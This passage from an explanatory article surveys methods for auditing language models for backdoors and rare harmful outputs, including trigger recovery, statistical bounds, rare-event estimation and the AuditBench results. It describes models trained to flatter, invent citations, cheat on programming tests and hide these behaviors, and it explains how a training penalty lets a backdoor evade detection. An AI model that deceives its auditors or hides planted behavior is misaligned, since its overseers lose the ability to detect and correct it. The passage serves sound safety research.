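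For one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. In all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, the top candidate was part of the planted trigger. The training data also included harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method wasn't just finding any phrase that often came before a question. In an earlier set of six models, a filter that deleted the recovered token from prompts reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% on average, without reducing accuracy on other prompts.

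An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the poisoned training that kept the trigger's score low. The method then found no trigger token in any of the eight models trained this way, though the trigger still worked every time. Training only the later layers and making random changes of a normal size to the earlier ones also defeated the method, with no downside for the attacker. The method requires the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, and Khilar tested it only on models with at most half a billion parameters. TrojAI's experience with weight analysis is a reason to doubt that the method would work as well on large models.

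Methods that read a trigger from leaked text or from the weights look for particular tokens, so they may fail if the trigger is a meaning that an attacker can express in many ways. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers of this kind, such as any indication that the year is 2028. They searched for vectors that cause the planted behavior when added to a model's internal activations, then compared those vectors with known internal features to interpret them. This identified the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

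## What follows when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an auditor draws n prompts independently from some distribution and none of them elicits the target behavior. The solution density p may still be above zero, but it probably isn't large, because n misses in a row have probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n independently sampled prompts elicits the behavior, the 95% upper bound on the density, meaning the fraction of prompts that elicit it, is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is accurate for n above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise overestimate the safety of a procedure with no reported complications.

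After a million misses, the bound is three in a million. If users then send a billion prompts a day from the same distribution, the model could show the behavior up to 3,000 times a day without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one case a day takes three billion misses. Even then, a density at the bound would produce at least one case on 63% of days.

The 95% means that if the density is above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests will find nothing. How likely the density is to be below 3/n also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand. For example, an auditor might not know whether they have model B, which says "yes" only to a secret ten-token prompt, or its twin, which almost certainly never says "yes". A million misses would leave the odds almost unchanged, because both models would almost surely produce them.

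The draws also have to be independent. If an auditor tests 1,000 small variations of each of 1,000 prompts, and the variations of a prompt always behave alike, the million tests count as only 1,000 independent draws, and the bound is 0.3%.

A failed gradient-guided search gives no such bound, because it chooses each prompt based on the last one rather than drawing prompts independently from a stated distribution. Such a search is far more likely than random sampling to find a rare prompt, but its failure is much harder to interpret.

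### When someone else picks the prompts

The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the distribution the auditor sampled. If a million random ten-token prompts all fail, as many as $3\times10^{41}$ of the $10^{47}$ possible prompts could still elicit the behavior. An attacker needs only one of them and has no reason to pick it at random. To rule out success by an attacker who can send any prompt, the auditor needs a formal proof that no prompt elicits the behavior, and current verifiers can produce such proofs only for much smaller problems.

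Ordinary users can also send prompts outside the tested distribution without trying to. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no instruction to make the rewordings more effective. They then estimated how often several models would answer each version. For one request, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording, so testing only the original wording would have greatly understated the risk.

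Checking only one output per prompt can also mislead. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, an automated judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74% of them. Some of those flags may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

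### Probabilities too small to sample

Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. This method draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.5 in the altered one, each bad answer from the altered model counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a hit. About 250 of 500 samples will be bad answers, which add up to about 0.05 of a hit. Dividing by 500 gives the original probability of 0.0001.

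The altered models were copies of the original with a vector added to their internal activations, which made refusals less likely. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports some estimates as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, but that comparison can't confirm any far below one in 10,000.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how likely a random prompt is to produce a given token under greedy decoding. This probability is that token's solution density. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true densities, then picked 256 target tokens with densities between one in a billion and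 one in 100,000.

Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If that many random prompts all miss, the 3/n bound is about $5\times10^{-5}$, which is above every density in the test. Random sampling therefore can't tell most of these targets apart.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples each token more often if the gradient suggests that it favors the target. The other takes a random walk through the space of prompts, with token swaps adapted from GCG, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens. Both have to find prompts that work, so they are at least as hard as the search itself. If they find none, they return zero, and the auditor still has to interpret a failed search.

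Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model produces a target output even when no sampled prompt has produced it. It runs the model on ordinary random prompts, takes the vectors just before the output, and estimates how often such vectors would fall in the region that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each vector into a part that points toward the target and a remainder, then recombines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion combinations.

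Recombining parts from different prompts helps when the target requires both parts to be unusual. Suppose each is unusual in a way that happens once in 10,000 prompts. About 6.6 of the 65,536 prompts will have the first unusual part and about 6.6 will have the second, but probably none will have both. About 43 of the recombined vectors will have both, which gives the correct estimate of $10^{-8}$ if the parts are independent. If the unusual parts tend to occur together in real prompts, the estimate is too low.

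Importance sampling did best in the experiments, followed by extrapolation. A simpler version of extrapolation that assumes a normal distribution was barely better than a constant guess. The random walk did better on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it might work where search is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given 256-bit hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random. The same reasoning would not expose a planted secret, because it gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, for both model B and its twin. The true density is about $10^{-47}$ for model B and almost certainly zero for the twin.

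### Which mistakes cost more?

Comparing these methods requires a score for wrong estimates, and the score that Wu and Hilton used is undefined when an estimate is zero. They got around this by first adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a real auditor doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero. It has a setting, α, for how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Ignoring the small correction that keeps the score finite, the penalties are:

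| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 2, this is the score that Wu and Hilton used.

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors and measures, for each one, the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It discards the vectors with the largest gaps, replaces them with copies of the others, and changes the copies at random without letting their gaps grow as large as those of the discarded vectors. It repeats this until the target token has the highest score. If half of the vectors survive each round and this takes 30 rounds, the estimate is $(1/2)^{30}$, or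 about one in a billion.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. Recombining vectors gave estimates that were too high, especially for rare targets. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. At α = 1.5, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination beat splitting because that score penalizes overestimates lightly. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination, since it errs on the high side.

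The benchmark's true densities are also uncertain. An output with a density of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured density has a standard error of nearly 50%. A more basic problem is that multilevel splitting moves activation vectors freely, so some of the vectors it counts may not correspond to any text, just as a soft prompt may have no hard equivalent. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certification. All of these results come from models with at most four layers and cover only single-token outputs.

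### Forecasting from a small test

A test in which no prompt produces the behavior can still contain a warning if some prompts came closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled output shows the behavior. They then extrapolate from the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that for large n it roughly follows

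$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose the left side is 16 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000, so it halves with every tenfold increase. The corresponding elicitation probabilities are about one in nine million and one in 3,000, and someone who sampled one output per prompt would very likely see nothing. But the formula predicts 1.8% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 14% for the worst of 100,000.

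In most of the experiments on misuse, the prompts asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances, and the behavior was a particular sentence or keyword. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, any answer containing the relevant keyword counted. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

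The forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Jones, Tong and colleagues did not study what happens when this changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on a logarithmic scale, though they regard the step to billions as only slightly more extrapolation. The method also needs a trend to extrapolate, and there is none with model B because no prompt in the test comes any closer to "yes" than the others.

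The same paper points out that optimizing for a behavior also produces errors. A search can find a prompt too strange for anyone to type, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong prompts or got stuck. A forecast is therefore more useful for assessing ordinary use, while a search is more useful for assessing deliberate attacks.

### Guarantees for a whole set of outcomes

An auditor may want to know everything a user can make a model do. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the reachable set by drawing random prompts and recording which outcomes occur. They first divide the outcomes into N categories, for example ten levels of formality. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, then m draws all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of the N outcomes is at most N times that. To keep it below δ, they need

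$$m\ge\frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

and they also require m to be at least N. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ten outcomes take 528 draws. A single outcome takes 299, which is the 3/n rule again.

The guarantee requires independent draws and a finite number of categories, but no knowledge of the model. Cheng and colleagues call an outcome unreachable, at the chosen confidence, if it doesn't appear among the draws. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that the outcome has a probability below p under the chosen distribution of prompts. Under their definition, "yes" would count as unreachable for model B, although the builder can produce it at will.

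They also estimate which outcomes are reachable from most starting texts by keeping only those they reached from every start in a random sample. If the individual estimates contain no errors, an outcome that is reachable from fewer than 90% of starts has less than a 0.3% chance of being reached from all 57 starts in a random sample.

In the main experiment, a user asked for a story with a given level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1, then gave standardized feedback over five turns. None of the three small language models covered the full range without examples. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the range, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. Other tasks were easier, and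 Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request.

Cheng and colleagues had checked beforehand that some input reaches the formality values they asked for. The gaps therefore show only that these particular requests don't work reliably, and another prompt still might. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees do not carry over to another distribution of prompts. Bhargava and colleagues instead used an optimizing search to find reachable sets, which show what the best available prompt can do.

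### How often does an audit miss what is there?

When a search doesn't sample from a fixed distribution, researchers can measure its miss rate on cases with a known answer, as Carlini and colleagues did with their brute-force targets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for open-ended audits, in which the investigator doesn't know what behavior to look for. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

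The team planted each behavior in two ways, using sample conversations that show it or made-up documents that describe it. Because the models often disclosed the behavior when asked, the team then trained them not to disclose it, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that one of them described the planted behavior. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

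| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of answers whose openings a helper model wrote | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of messages the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of raw text the model continued | 58.0% |

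In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results at once. When the investigator had to write these inputs itself, the same techniques gave no improvement over ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool for continuing raw text, the investigator never used it.

Some tools made the results worse by distracting the investigator. The honesty vector often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped somewhat on the easiest models but tended to hurt on those with the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could have relevant evidence and still not reach the right guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed internal features related to competitive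 programming, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions.

How the team trained a model mattered as much as which tool was used. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

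We can use these rates to calculate how much an unsuccessful audit should reassure us. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides a behavior like these, and that an audit of a clean model always finds nothing. If the audit finds a hidden behavior 35.5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 39%. At the best tool's rate of 58%, it falls to 30%. Lowering it to 1% would require an audit that finds hidden behaviors 99% of the time. We can't use the benchmark to check whether audits of clean models do find nothing, because the investigator always had to submit ten guesses.

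Repeating the same audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because that average covers both behaviors that ordinary chat nearly always reveals, such as flattery, and behaviors it almost never reveals. Ordinary chat revealed one model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while two of the batch tools each revealed it in 15, so a different kind of search would add more than another run of the same one. The summaries from the other auditing agent lowered the overall success rate, but raised it from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users who are wrong.

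A miss rate from *AuditBench* applies to behaviors that resemble the 14 in the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviors from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely in ordinary training, so the miss rate for the latter could be higher. Any feasible search would miss a trigger hidden by cryptography close to 100% of the time.
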